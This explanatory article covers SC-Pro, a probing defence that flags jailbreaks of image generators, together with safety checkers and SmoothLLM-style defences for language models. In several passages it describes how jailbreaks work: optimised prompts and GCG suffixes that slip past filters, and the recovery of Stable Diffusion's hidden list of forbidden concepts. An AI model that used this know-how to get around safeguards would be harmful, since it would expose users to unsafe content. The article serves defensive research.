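# Random and circular prompt changes as a defence against jailbreaks of image generators

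## What is a jailbreak of an image generator, and where can a defence act?

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning model that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. People use these models for illustration, design and photo editing, but they can also produce pornography, gore and hateful imagery. Developers therefore add safeguards, very often a safety checker, which is a classifier that labels a prompt or a generated picture safe or unsafe. A jailbreak is a request that gets the generator to produce content its safeguards exist to prevent. Generators often produce harmful content when given unsafe prompts. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) turned ordinary news captions into unsafe prompts, ran them on a range of modern models and had people judge 1,500 of the pictures. Harmful content appeared for 89.2 per cent of the gore-related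 prompts and 47.6 per cent of the sexually explicit ones.

Two kinds of defence, probing and prompt rewriting, work on the generator's input without retraining the generator. Probing generates pictures from several slightly changed inputs, checks each one, and blocks the request if too many are unsafe. Park, Hwang and colleagues at Yonsei University proposed the main example, spherical or circular probing, in *SC-Pro* (2025), having first released it under the name CROPS. Prompt rewriting replaces the user's text with other text before generation.

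### From prompt to picture

Most experiments on these defences use Stable Diffusion, an open model that Stability AI released in August 2022, or its larger successor SDXL. Both are latent diffusion models. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computation. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, while latent diffusion models work on much smaller arrays of numbers. An autoencoder, which is trained first, uses one network to compress a picture into such an array and another to restore the picture from it. A Stable Diffusion picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, while its compressed array has 16,384 numbers.

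Suppose a user asks for an astronaut riding a horse. A text encoder splits the request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into a prompt embedding, an array of numbers with one row per token. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Separately, the program generates an array of random numbers, called the latent, as the starting point for the picture.

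The generator then removes noise from the latent, step by step. It can do so because of how it was trained. During training, the program takes a compressed picture z₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so zₜ is almost pure noise when t is large. The network receives zₜ and t and predicts the noise ε, and training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and ε. To generate an image, the program starts from a random latent and runs the process in reverse. The network predicts the noise in the latent, the program subtracts part of it, and the cycle repeats, 100 times for Stable Diffusion and 50 for SDXL in the experiments of Park and colleagues.

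The prompt embedding enters at every step through cross-attention. For each position in the half-finished picture, the model weights every token by how well it matches that position, then feeds in the weighted mixture of token vectors. This is how "horse" affects one part of the picture more than another. After the last step, the decoder turns the array into pixels, and the safety checker examines the result before the user receives it.

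Leaving the checker aside, the process is a function x = M(z, p), where z is the latent, p the prompt embedding and x the picture. According to Park and colleagues, the prompt embedding mainly determines the subject of the picture, while the latent has more effect on fine detail and spatial arrangement. A user of an online service writes the text but does not choose the latent, so the same words give a different picture each time, and a jailbreak that got past the checker once may fail on the next attempt.

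Image-to-image editing adds a third input, a picture that the user supplies along with the prompt and the model changes. In inpainting, for instance, the user masks part of a photograph and describes what should fill the gap. An encoder compresses the supplied picture into an image embedding z_I, and the function becomes M(z, p, z_I). An attacker can also alter the picture's pixels to try to mislead the checker.

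### Three safety checkers

The defences discussed here mostly rely on existing checkers, so they are limited by what those checkers can recognise. Park and colleagues used Q16, MHSC and the checker built into Stable Diffusion.

Stability AI published the code of the built-in checker but not its list of forbidden concepts. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the code to work out how the checker operates. CLIP's image encoder converts the finished picture into an embedding, and the checker computes its cosine similarity to 17 fixed embeddings, one for each forbidden concept. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for an exact match. If any of the 17 similarities exceeds its own threshold, the user gets a black image. There are also three "special care" concepts, and a picture close to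 one of them lowers the 17 thresholds, which makes the checker stricter.

Rando and colleagues recovered the words behind the fixed embeddings by embedding a long list of candidates and looking for matches. They identified 15 of the 17 exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concern nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts refer to children. Nothing on the list covers violence or gore. The checker also makes odd mistakes on harmless requests. It blocked 8 of 15 attempts to generate a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when Rando and colleagues replaced him with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. Any defence that uses this checker repeatedly will also be affected by such associations.

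Q16 is named after the sixteenth question in *Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal for documenting training data. The question asks whether a dataset contains material that might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built Q16 to help people answer it for collections too large to inspect by hand. Q16 also uses CLIP, but with two learned text embeddings, one for acceptable and one for inappropriate pictures, and it gives each picture the label of the closer embedding. The training examples came from a database of 2,941 pictures that people had rated on a moral scale, with concepts such as harm, inequality and degradation at the negative end. The best version reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on that database. This is a good score, but the test photographs came from the same source as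 the training examples and differ from the output of a generator under attack.

Yiting Qu's group built MHSC, a multi-headed safety classifier, for *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), a study of what text-to-image models produce when people misuse them. MHSC fits the task most closely because its training images came from generators. It covers five categories: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) used MHSC as a second check on its own measurements.

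Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) later compared all three in *UnsafeBench*, using about 10,000 pictures they had labelled by hand. The table gives each checker's F1 score on the AI-generated pictures. F1 combines the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe with the share of unsafe pictures that the checker flags, and a perfect checker scores 1.

| Checker | Built to recognise | Learned from | F1, sexual | F1, violent |
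|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's built-in checker | Nudity and sexual content | Fixed embeddings of words | 0.727 | Not covered |
| Q16 | Morally negative content in datasets | Real-world pictures | Not covered | 0.612 |
| MHSC | Sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content | AI-generated pictures | 0.815 | 0.533 |

The checkers get modest scores even when nobody is trying to fool them. The labels may account for some of the shortfall, since the annotators agreed only moderately about which pictures were unsafe. A gap in Q16's training data is more directly relevant to SC-Pro. Qu and colleagues compared that data with eleven categories of unsafe picture and concluded that it does not support detection of sexual content. Much of the testing of SC-Pro uses sexual content, so we could infer little from a poor result for Q16 there about how it handles violence.

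### What an attack has to achieve

*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) defines an adversarial prompt relative to one that the filter blocks. The new prompt must pass the filter, and the resulting picture must still have similar visual content to the one that was blocked. The second condition is needed because a harmless request, such as one for a bowl of fruit, would also pass the filter. The paper illustrates this with a filter against pictures of cats and dogs, used as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. A prompt that passes this filter but produces a picture of an empty sofa does not count as a successful attack.

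When the checker examines pictures, the attacker needs a forbidden picture that the checker wrongly passes. This is difficult because a good checker responds to broadly the same features that make a picture forbidden. The task is less constrained when a filter reads only the prompt, because the picture does not have to pass a check. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) states this task as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker makes the output as harmful as possible while keeping the apparent toxicity of the input below a threshold.

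The usual measure of success, the bypass rate, captures only half of this. Park and colleagues report it as the percentage of requests that a defence lets through, which should be high for harmless prompts and low for attacks. They compute it from the checker's verdicts, so an attack prompt that produces a blurred or innocent picture counts as a bypass even though no forbidden content reached anyone. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of their attacked pictures were too poor in quality to judge.

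Their experiments draw on three collections of attacks:

- SneakyPrompt, from 2023, finds its prompts by automated search.
- MMA-Diffusion, from 2024, optimises the text of a prompt and, for image editing, alters the supplied picture as well.
- I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts" and published in 2023, consists of prompts that people wrote.

Park and colleagues call all of these prompts adversarial, which blurs a useful distinction. In the narrower sense, an adversarial prompt is a jailbreak prompt whose wording someone searched for or optimised to get past a safeguard, and it often reads strangely. SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion produce such prompts. The I2P prompts are closer to meaning-based jailbreaks, which use ordinary language and work through what they describe. The 200 that Park and colleagues selected from I2P all have sexual themes, so they test only one category of content,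 although the name I2P suggests a wider range.

These models and attacks date from 2022 to 2024 and are no longer current. Hosted generators in late 2026 are closed services such as OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which appears in the references of *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026). Many researchers now study multimodal language models that read text and pictures and generate pictures themselves. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* calls this an emerging paradigm and finds that such models are more prone to generating unsafe pictures than diffusion models are. Stable Diffusion remains useful for research because anyone can change its latent or prompt embedding directly, which an outsider cannot do with a closed service.

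### Where a defence can act

Liu and colleagues sort attacks and defences by whether they operate at the input, the encoder, the generator or the output. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) makes a simpler distinction between detecting unsafe content with a checker and removing it from what the model can produce. Together, the two schemes give a developer four options.

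Retraining changes the generator itself. A developer can leave unsafe pictures out of the training data, or fine-tune a finished model until it no longer produces a given concept. Rando and colleagues thought that carefully selecting the training data would probably be much more effective than any filter on the output. But this has to happen before release, so it can't help someone who has already adopted a model. Fine-tuning can be done after release, but Park and colleagues point out that attacks have also bypassed methods for erasing concepts.

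Steering intervenes while the picture forms, without changing the network's weights. Safe Latent Diffusion, a 2023 variant of Stable Diffusion, works this way. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) first gives each prompt a safety score based on its distance from known malicious and known benign examples. Prompts that score above a threshold go through ordinary generation. For the rest, the system finds the unsafe regions of the picture and sanitises them, so the user still receives a picture.

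Filters decide whether to block a request before or after the image is generated. Yang and colleagues distinguish filters that check text, pictures or both. A text filter may match words against a list, or block any prompt whose embedding is too close to that of a forbidden phrase. Yang and colleagues class Stable Diffusion's built-in checker as a text-and-image filter, since it compares pictures with the embeddings of words. The label is a little misleading, because those words are fixed in advance and the checker doesn't use the user's prompt.

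The remaining option is to change the input, which developers do either to detect an attack or to generate something safer. SC-Pro detects attacks by generating pictures from changed versions of the input. A safety checker judges these pictures, and the system then passes or blocks the original request. Prompt rewriting aims for a safer result by replacing the user's prompt and generating the picture the user receives from the new text.

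Detectors and rewriters fail in different ways. A detector that errs on a harmless request wrongly refuses it, while a rewriter returns a picture that is not quite what the user asked for, possibly without any sign that the text was altered. Against attacks, SC-Pro depends on its checker recognising at least some of the test pictures, so repeating the check sixteen times will not help if the checker cannot recognise violence. A rewriter can work without a picture checker, but then it has to remove the harmful meaning from the text by itself, and no later step will catch what it leaves in.

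## How does random or circular probing work?

SC-Pro relies on Park and colleagues' finding that attacks on image generators are not robust to small changes. An attack may produce a forbidden picture that the safety checker wrongly passes, but if the input shifts slightly, the checker often flags the new picture. A harmless request should keep producing pictures that the checker passes.

### The procedure

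Suppose a user asks an online service for an astronaut riding a horse, and the service runs SC-Pro with N probes. Park and colleagues used N = 16. The operator has decided in advance which input to change: the latent, the prompt embedding or, in image editing, the embedding of the supplied picture. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The text encoder turns the prompt into a prompt embedding, and the program draws a random latent, just as in ordinary generation.
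2. The program makes N slightly different versions of the chosen input and leaves the other inputs alone.
3. The generator produces a picture from each version.
4. The safety checker labels each of the N pictures safe or unsafe.
5. The program computes the safe share, which is the fraction of the N pictures that the checker labelled safe.
6. If the safe share exceeds a threshold, the user receives the picture that belongs to the unchanged input. Otherwise the service blocks the request.

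In symbols, let v be the chosen input, v₁ to v_N its changed versions, and x₁ to x_N the resulting pictures. If the operator probes the prompt embedding, for example, then xᵢ = M(z, pᵢ), where M is the generator, z the latent and pᵢ the i-th version of the embedding. Let C(x) equal 1 when the checker labels picture x safe and 0 when it labels it unsafe. The safe share S, which the paper calls "safeness", is

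S = [C(x₁) + C(x₂) + … + C(x_N)] / N

and the request passes only if

S > S_th

where S_th is the threshold. If the checker passes 14 of 16 pictures, S is 14/16, or 0.875.

No step requires training, so an operator can replace the generator or the checker and keep the rest of the procedure. The operator needs access to the system's internals, however, because the program has to alter the latent or an embedding before the generator uses it.

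The results depend somewhat on which input is probed. In tests on text-to-image models, probing the prompt embedding caught more adversarial prompts, while probing the latent blocked fewer harmless ones. Park and colleagues prioritised detection, so they made the prompt embedding the default. For image editing, they got the best overall results by probing the embedding of the supplied picture.

An alternative that needs less computation generates only one picture, adds noise to copies of it and checks the copies. In tests, it let through about twice as many SneakyPrompt attacks as probing did. Adding noise to a finished picture tests how stable the checker's result is, but does not change the picture's subject or composition. Changing the input affects the whole generating process and can produce a picture with different content.

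Some of the variation among the pictures may come from the generator itself. Some generation procedures add fresh noise at every step, so even two identical inputs give different pictures, and the safe share reflects this randomness as well. *Search at the Cost of Sampling* (2026), which looks for starting latents that give better pictures, runs Stable Diffusion with a procedure that adds no noise after the start. The latent and the prompt then fully determine the picture, so any difference between two probes must come from the probing.

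### Spherical probing

SC-Pro has two ways of making the N versions. In spherical probing, the program draws a new random vector εᵢ for each probe. The vector has as many numbers as the input, and each number comes from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The i-th version of the input is

vᵢ = v + η · √d · εᵢ / ‖εᵢ‖

Here d is the count of numbers in the input, ‖εᵢ‖ is the length of the random vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and η is the noise scale, which the operator sets. Dividing by ‖εᵢ‖ keeps only the random vector's direction, and multiplying by η√d fixes the probe's distance from the original.

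Suppose the input is four numbers, v = (0.5, 1.0, −0.3, 0.8), with η = 0.15, and the program draws ε = (1, −2, 0, 2). This vector has length 3, and √d is 2, so the program multiplies each entry by 0.15 · 2 / 3 = 0.1. It adds the result, (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2), to v and gets (0.6, 0.8, −0.3, 1.0). The new point is exactly 0.3 away from v, as it would be for any other draw of ε.

All the probes therefore lie on a sphere around the original input. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) proves that vectors drawn from a normal distribution and rescaled to the same length are spread evenly over the sphere, so the program favours no direction.

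The factor √d makes η comparable between inputs of different sizes. A vector with more numbers is longer even if each number is no larger, and √d accounts for this. The root mean square change per number therefore equals η for any input size. With η = 0.15, a typical number moves up or down by about 0.15.

The rescaling hardly matters for inputs this large. *NoiseDiffusion* (2024), a paper on blending pictures, proves that a standard normal vector with n numbers almost always has a length close to √n. With 16,384 numbers, the length is usually within a unit or two of 128. Adding η · εᵢ to the input without rescaling would therefore put the probes at nearly the same distance, which helps explain why "random probing" and "spherical probing" are both reasonable names for the method.

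### Circular probing

Circular probing draws only two random vectors, e₁ and e₂, for the whole batch. They define a plane through the original input, and the program spaces the probes evenly around a circle in that plane. The formula can take this form:

vᵢ = v + η · [(cos θᵢ − 1) · e₁ + sin θᵢ · e₂], with θᵢ = 2πi / N and i = 0, 1, …, N − 1

The angle θᵢ gives the position on the circle. At θ = 0 both terms are zero, so the first probe is the unchanged original input. The circle therefore passes through the original, whereas the sphere in the other method is centred on it.

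The distance from the original consequently varies from probe to probe. Suppose that e₁ and e₂ each have length √d and stand at right angles. Two independent normal vectors come very close to this when d is large. By Pythagoras, the squared distance is

η²d · [(cos θ − 1)² + sin² θ] = η²d · (2 − 2 cos θ) = 4η²d · sin²(θ/2)

and so the distance is 2η√d · sin(θ/2). It rises from zero at the original to 2η√d at the opposite side of the circle, twice the distance of a spherical probe with the same η.

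In the toy example, e₁ is (2, 0, 0, 0) and e₂ is (0, 2, 0, 0). A quarter of the way round the circle, the program adds (−0.3, 0.3, 0, 0) to v, which moves it by about 0.42. Halfway round, it adds (−0.6, 0, 0, 0), which moves v by 0.6.

With N = 16, neighbouring probes are 22.5 degrees apart on the circle, and the original is one of the 16. The two probes on each side of it are closer to it than a spherical probe would be, and the other eleven are farther away. The average distance from the original is about 1.27 times that of spherical probing. Because circular probing makes larger changes on average, comparing the two methods at the same η tests the size of the changes as well as the shape of the probe pattern.

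Circular probes also resemble one another more than spherical probes do. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so two spherical probes lie about 1.41 · η√d apart, compared with only about 0.39 · η√d for two neighbours on the circle. Park and colleagues suggest that this restricted randomness is one reason circular probing is often less effective, since the circle covers only two of the many dimensions of the latent and the embeddings.

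### How large the changes are

To calculate the distances, we need d for each input. For Stable Diffusion's latent, d is 16,384. For the prompt embedding, it is 59,136, because *Which Way from B to A* (Karris, Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes the embedding as a matrix with 77 rows and 768 columns. The text encoder pads short prompts to fill all 77 rows, so a five-word prompt has an embedding the same size as a fifty-word prompt.

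SDXL works with larger arrays. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) gives its latent as 4 × 128 × 128 for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. SDXL also joins the outputs of two text encoders, and the model's own paper, *SDXL* (2023), gives the combined width as 2,048. With 77 rows, that comes to 157,696 numbers. (SDXL receives a separate summary vector for the whole prompt too, which this count leaves out.)

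In image editing, the size of the picture embedding depends on how the editing model takes in the supplied picture. The inpainting version of Stable Diffusion compresses the masked picture into four channels at an eighth of the original height and width, according to sd-legacy's *Stable Diffusion Inpainting model card*. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, this gives 16,384 numbers, as many as in the latent.

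Park and colleagues tried noise scales from 0.05 to 0.3 and chose 0.15 for Stable Diffusion. Above 0.2, SC-Pro blocked many more harmless prompts. The table uses 0.15 throughout, including in the rows for SDXL, the larger model.

| Input | d | √d | Distance of every spherical probe | Distance of the farthest circular probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, latent | 16,384 | 128 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
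| Stable Diffusion, prompt embedding | 59,136 | 243.2 | 36.5 | 73.0 |
| Stable Diffusion inpainting, picture embedding | 16,384 | 128 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| SDXL, latent | 65,536 | 256 | 38.4 | 76.8 |
| SDXL, prompt embedding | 157,696 | 397.1 | 59.6 | 119.1 |

A spherical probe changes the latent only slightly. The latent is a standard normal vector with a length of about √d, and the probe moves it by about 15 per cent of that length, which turns its direction by some 8.5 degrees. A user who submits the same words again gets a new, unrelated latent, which in Stable Diffusion lies about 181 units from the old one, more than nine times as far as a spherical probe. Latent probing therefore examines only the close surroundings of one starting point.

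The probes are also slightly longer than the original latent, because the added noise is nearly at right angles to it. In Stable Diffusion, η = 0.15 increases the length from 128 to about 129.4. With η = 0.3 the length would reach 133.6, which is almost never seen in ordinary random latents, so the generator would be working from an input unlike those it saw in training. The farthest circular probe reaches 133.6 at η = 0.15. *CCS* (2025) describes a picture-variation method that avoids such growth by moving the latent along the surface of its sphere, so that its length stays the same and the pictures stay good.

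The 15 per cent figure does not apply to the prompt embedding. A trained encoder produces the embedding's numbers, so nothing guarantees that its length is close to √d. The typical change to each number is still 0.15, but how much that matters depends on how widely the numbers vary between prompts and how the generator uses them. This is one reason to choose η by experiment, as Park and colleagues did, instead of deriving it from the geometry.

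### From sixteen verdicts to one decision

In the first version of the paper, Park and colleagues set the threshold for text-to-image models at 15/16. The share of safe pictures must exceed the threshold, so a single flagged picture blocks the request. This is the strictest useful setting for 16 probes, because a threshold of 1 would block every request. For image editing they used 14/16, which allows at most one flagged picture.

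The strict rule turns occasional flags into frequent refusals. If the checker flags each probe independently with probability q, a request passes at a threshold of 15/16 only if all 16 pictures pass, which has probability (1 − q)¹⁶. An attack that the checker flags 10 per cent of the time would pass with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 per cent, compared with 90 per cent under the checker alone. A harmless prompt that the checker flags 1 per cent of the time would be refused with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 per cent.

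With a threshold of 14/16, we add the cases in which the checker flags exactly one picture, so the probability becomes (1 − q)¹⁶ + 16q(1 − q)¹⁵. The table compares the two thresholds under the same assumption of independence.

| Chance that the checker flags a probe | Request passes, threshold 15/16 | Request passes, threshold 14/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 99% |
| 5% | 44% | 81% |
| 10% | 19% | 51% |
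| 20% | 3% | 14% |
| 50% | 0.002% | 0.03% |

Tolerating one flag nearly eliminates the refusals in the first row, but it also lets through about half of the attacks in the third. The number of probes involves the same trade-off. If every picture has to be safe, four probes let through the attack with a 10 per cent flag rate 66 per cent of the time, and the harmless prompt with a 1 per cent flag rate 96 per cent of the time. With 32 probes, the figures are 3 per cent and 72 per cent. Extra probes help separate attacks from harmless requests only if the checker flags their pictures at different rates.

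The verdicts are not really independent, because all 16 pictures come from nearly the same input. In an extreme case, the checker flags every probe for a tenth of attacks and no probe for the rest. The average flag rate is still 10 per cent, but 90 per cent of attacks pass, and 16 probes catch no more attacks than one would. Similarly, if the checker's 1 per cent of errors on harmless prompts all fall on the same few prompts, 99 per cent of harmless prompts pass instead of 85 per cent. In general, for a given average flag rate, the more the flags cluster on particular requests, the more requests of both kinds pass at the strict threshold.

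Clustering hurts users whose harmless requests trigger one of a checker's odd associations. Stable Diffusion's checker blocked 8 of Rando and colleagues' 15 swimsuit pictures of Donald Trump. With the plain checker, a user could try again and would soon succeed. If the probes were flagged independently and at the same rate, the chance of 16 safe pictures in a row would be about 5 in a million, so SC-Pro would almost always refuse the request.

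### What happens to the words and to the finished picture

SC-Pro leaves the words of the prompt unchanged, although the abstract mentions "small changes in text prompts or input latents". Karris and colleagues split Stable Diffusion into two functions, one that turns text into an embedding and one that turns an embedding into a picture. SC-Pro adds its noise between the two. It runs the text encoder once, on exactly what the user typed, and then perturbs the resulting array, including the rows that only hold padding.

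The encoder has a limited vocabulary and accepts a limited number of tokens, so only finitely many embeddings correspond to any text. A random point near one of them almost certainly corresponds to none, so a log of the probes would contain no altered sentences for a moderator to read. Adding noise to the embedding also lets SC-Pro make much finer changes than rewording the prompt would. Replacing even one word in a short prompt can change what the user asked for, whereas the operator can make the noise as small as they like.

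SC-Pro uses the probes only to detect attacks. When a request passes, the user receives the ordinary picture, made from the unchanged prompt embedding and latent, and the service can discard the probe images. A harmless user whose request passes therefore waits longer but gets the same picture quality. If an attacker's request passes, SC-Pro does nothing to make the picture milder. A variant of SC-Pro that generates the probes with a faster model treats passing requests the same way, since it still uses the original generator for the picture the user receives.

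### From CROPS to SC-Pro

The paper exists in two versions with different titles. Park, Ryu and colleagues (2025) released the method in *CROPS* on 9 January. The abstract in that month's listing expands the name as "Circular or RandOm Prompts for Safety", but the paper itself uses "Probing" instead of "Prompts". The word "Prompts" makes it even easier to think that the method edits text. On 27 May the same six people replaced the paper with a revised version called *SC-Pro*, short for "Spherical or Circular Probing". Random probing became spherical probing, and the one-step variant, CROPS-1, became SC-Pro-o. The revision dropped "model-agnostic" from the title and abstract but kept "training-free" in the title.

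The versions also differ over whether the unperturbed input counts as one of the spherical probes. In circular probing it always does, since the circle starts there. Counting it slightly weakens the test for attacks that have already fooled the checker, because one of the 16 verdicts is then certain to be "safe". That leaves 15 chances to catch the attack, so the 10 per cent attack from the earlier example passes 21 per cent of the time instead of 19.

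At a threshold of 15/16, SC-Pro never approves a request whose ordinary picture the checker flags, because that picture is one of the probes and a single flag blocks the request. If it were left out, all 16 variants could pass the check even though the picture the user is about to receive would fail it. At 14/16, SC-Pro can still approve a request if the ordinary picture is the only one flagged. Park and colleagues looked for such cases among their image-editing attacks, where they used 14/16, and found none. An operator can rule them out by also running the ordinary check on the final picture.

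The last change is in how the threshold is chosen. In January, Park and colleagues compared thresholds from 1/16 to 15/16 and picked one value for text-to-image models and one for image editing. With the same threshold for every checker, one that often flags harmless pictures will block a large share of harmless requests. In May, they instead chose thresholds that let at least 85 per cent of harmless prompts pass. This makes it easier to compare how many attacks different checkers stop, because they all meet the same minimum for harmless prompts.

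If we again assume that flags are independent, a checker can meet the 85 per cent requirement at a threshold of 15/16 only if it flags no more than about 1 per cent of the probe pictures from harmless prompts. At 14/16, it can flag up to about 4.3 per cent. An operator with a less accurate checker therefore has to use a looser threshold, which makes an attack more likely to pass. The requirement also allows up to 15 per cent of harmless requests to fail, which may be acceptable in a laboratory comparison but would be a lot for a public service. To let 99 per cent of harmless requests pass at the 15/16 threshold, an operator would need a checker that wrongly flags no more than about 1 probe picture in 1,600.

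## Why should a small random change expose an adversarial prompt, and does it guarantee anything?

An adversarial prompt must produce a forbidden picture and get it past the safety checker, and few inputs do both. The fragility argument is that an attacker's search therefore tends to end in a narrow region of harmful but unflagged pictures. A small random change would then lead out of that region, to a picture that is still harmful but that the checker flags. An ordinary prompt does not depend on staying in a narrow region, so a prompt for an astronaut riding a horse still produces an astronaut riding a horse after the same change.

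Park and colleagues base the argument on two earlier findings. An attack that gets past a checker with one latent may fail with another, and researchers who blended latents or prompt embeddings found that small changes alter a picture but keep its meaning. They also show an attacked edit that passes Stable Diffusion's built-in checker next to pictures made from slightly changed inputs, and the checker flags some of those pictures. A single example chosen for a figure can't show how often this happens.

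*SafeGuider* (Qi and Zhang, 2025) provides some indirect support. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, the vector for the end-of-text marker summarises the whole prompt, and the paper found that these vectors are distributed differently for adversarial and harmless prompts. Adversarial prompts therefore occupy an unusual region of the embedding space, but that region may be wide enough that a small change doesn't move a prompt out of it.

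### How close to the boundary an attack must be

A simple model makes the argument more precise. Suppose the checker gives each picture a score and flags it if the score is above zero. An attack that passes has a score of −m, so m is its margin. When the program adds a small change δ to the input, the score changes by about w · δ, where w is the gradient of the score. A spherical probe has length η√d and a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, w · δ then behaves like a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation η‖w‖, and the checker flags the probe with probability

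q = Φ(−m / (η‖w‖))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table assumes 15 independent random probes and a rule that a single flag blocks the request.

| Margin, in units of η‖w‖ | Chance that the checker flags one probe | Chance that the request passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 16% | 7% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 98% |

Probing works well in this model if attacks have margins below about 1 and harmless prompts have margins above about 3. The first condition is plausible for an automated search that stops at its first success, because the search doesn't continue further past the boundary. The condition is also necessary, because a typical random step changes the score much less than a step of the same length along the gradient. The difference is a factor of √d, or about 243 for Stable Diffusion's prompt embedding.

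The straight-line model never gives a flag rate above one half. But if the attacker's search ended at a point where the score rises in most directions, the checker could flag nearly every probe. This stronger form of the fragility argument applies only to inputs that someone optimised. The weaker form requires only that the input lie near the checker's boundary, which could be equally true of a prompt that a person wrote, or of a harmless beach scene that scores just under the threshold.

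### Smoothing in language models

Researchers first used this idea against jailbreaks of large language models, which are trained to refuse harmful requests. In an attack called GCG, a program searches for a string of odd characters, the suffix, which makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that such suffixes are brittle. GCG succeeded 98 per cent of the time on the Vicuna model and 51 per cent on Llama 2. When they changed 10 per cent of a suffix's characters at random, success could fall below 1 per cent. (The text attributes this result to inserting characters and to replacing a continuous patch, while the figure's caption attributes it to swapping scattered characters.)

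The SmoothLLM defence makes N copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. It picks these characters from the whole prompt because an adversarial suffix could be anywhere in it. The language model answers every copy, and a judge program labels each answer as jailbroken or not. SmoothLLM takes a majority vote of the labels and returns a randomly chosen answer from the winning side. With swaps and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1 per cent on both models. With only two copies and 10 per cent of the characters changed, GCG still succeeded in 13.9 to 39.8 per cent of cases on Vicuna, depending on the type of change.

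Robey and colleagues also derived a guarantee, on one condition. They call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. Let α be the probability that a random copy changes that many. The probability that SmoothLLM returns a harmless answer is then the probability that the attack fails on at least half of the N copies:

P = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every whole t from N/2 to N

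With ten copies, P is 99.4 per cent if α is 0.8, but only 3 per cent if α is 0.2. The vote amplifies the more common result, so it helps only if the random changes usually break the attack.

The condition rarely holds, according to Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*. They measured how the success of GCG and PAIR, a second attack, changes with the number of altered characters on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. Instead of dropping to zero at some k, success declined gradually. For GCG on Llama 2 with swapped characters, they fitted the curve

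success ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which gives about 4 per cent at six changes and never falls below 1.3 per cent. They therefore propose a looser condition, under which an attack may still succeed with probability up to ε after k or more changes. This leads to a more believable guarantee, but someone has to estimate ε from known attacks, and the result covers only attackers who do not adapt to the defence.

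### How SmoothLLM has fared

PAIR is a harder test than GCG because it uses a second language model to write and refine a jailbreak in ordinary language, which brings its prompts closer to meaning-based jailbreaks. Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), who included Robey, found a much smaller effect on GPT-3.5 in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, with the success rate falling from 92 per cent to between 60 and 62 per cent.

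Ji and colleagues replaced random characters with changes that preserve meaning. Their defence, SemanticSmooth, has the language model rewrite the prompt in one of seven ways:

- correcting the spelling
- changing the tense
- substituting synonyms
- translating
- summarising
- paraphrasing
- reformatting

The model answers several rewritten copies of the prompt, and the defence takes a vote over the answers, as in SmoothLLM. In the best version, a small trained network chooses the rewrites for each prompt. It mostly picks summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling or tense changes for harmless prompts. Ji and colleagues trained this network partly on GCG and PAIR prompts, so its results against those two attacks may somewhat overstate how well it works.

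A third defence, RESTA, resembles SC-Pro more closely because it adds noise to embeddings (*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025). It perturbs the embeddings of the user's words ten times and takes a vote on each of the first 20 words or word fragments of the answer. It votes only on these because an answer that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

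The table compares the three defences on the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model picks Vicuna's answers over reference answers. The two studies used different reference answers, so scores in the last column can be compared only within a study.

| Study | Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | None | 100% | 100% | 86.9 |
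| Ji and colleagues | SmoothLLM, three types of change | 0–14% | 46–56% | 58.7–73.1 |
| Ji and colleagues | SemanticSmooth, trained choice | 2% | 20% | 84.4 |
| Hase and colleagues | None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5 |
| Hase and colleagues | SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8 |
| Hase and colleagues | RESTA, noise level 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3 |

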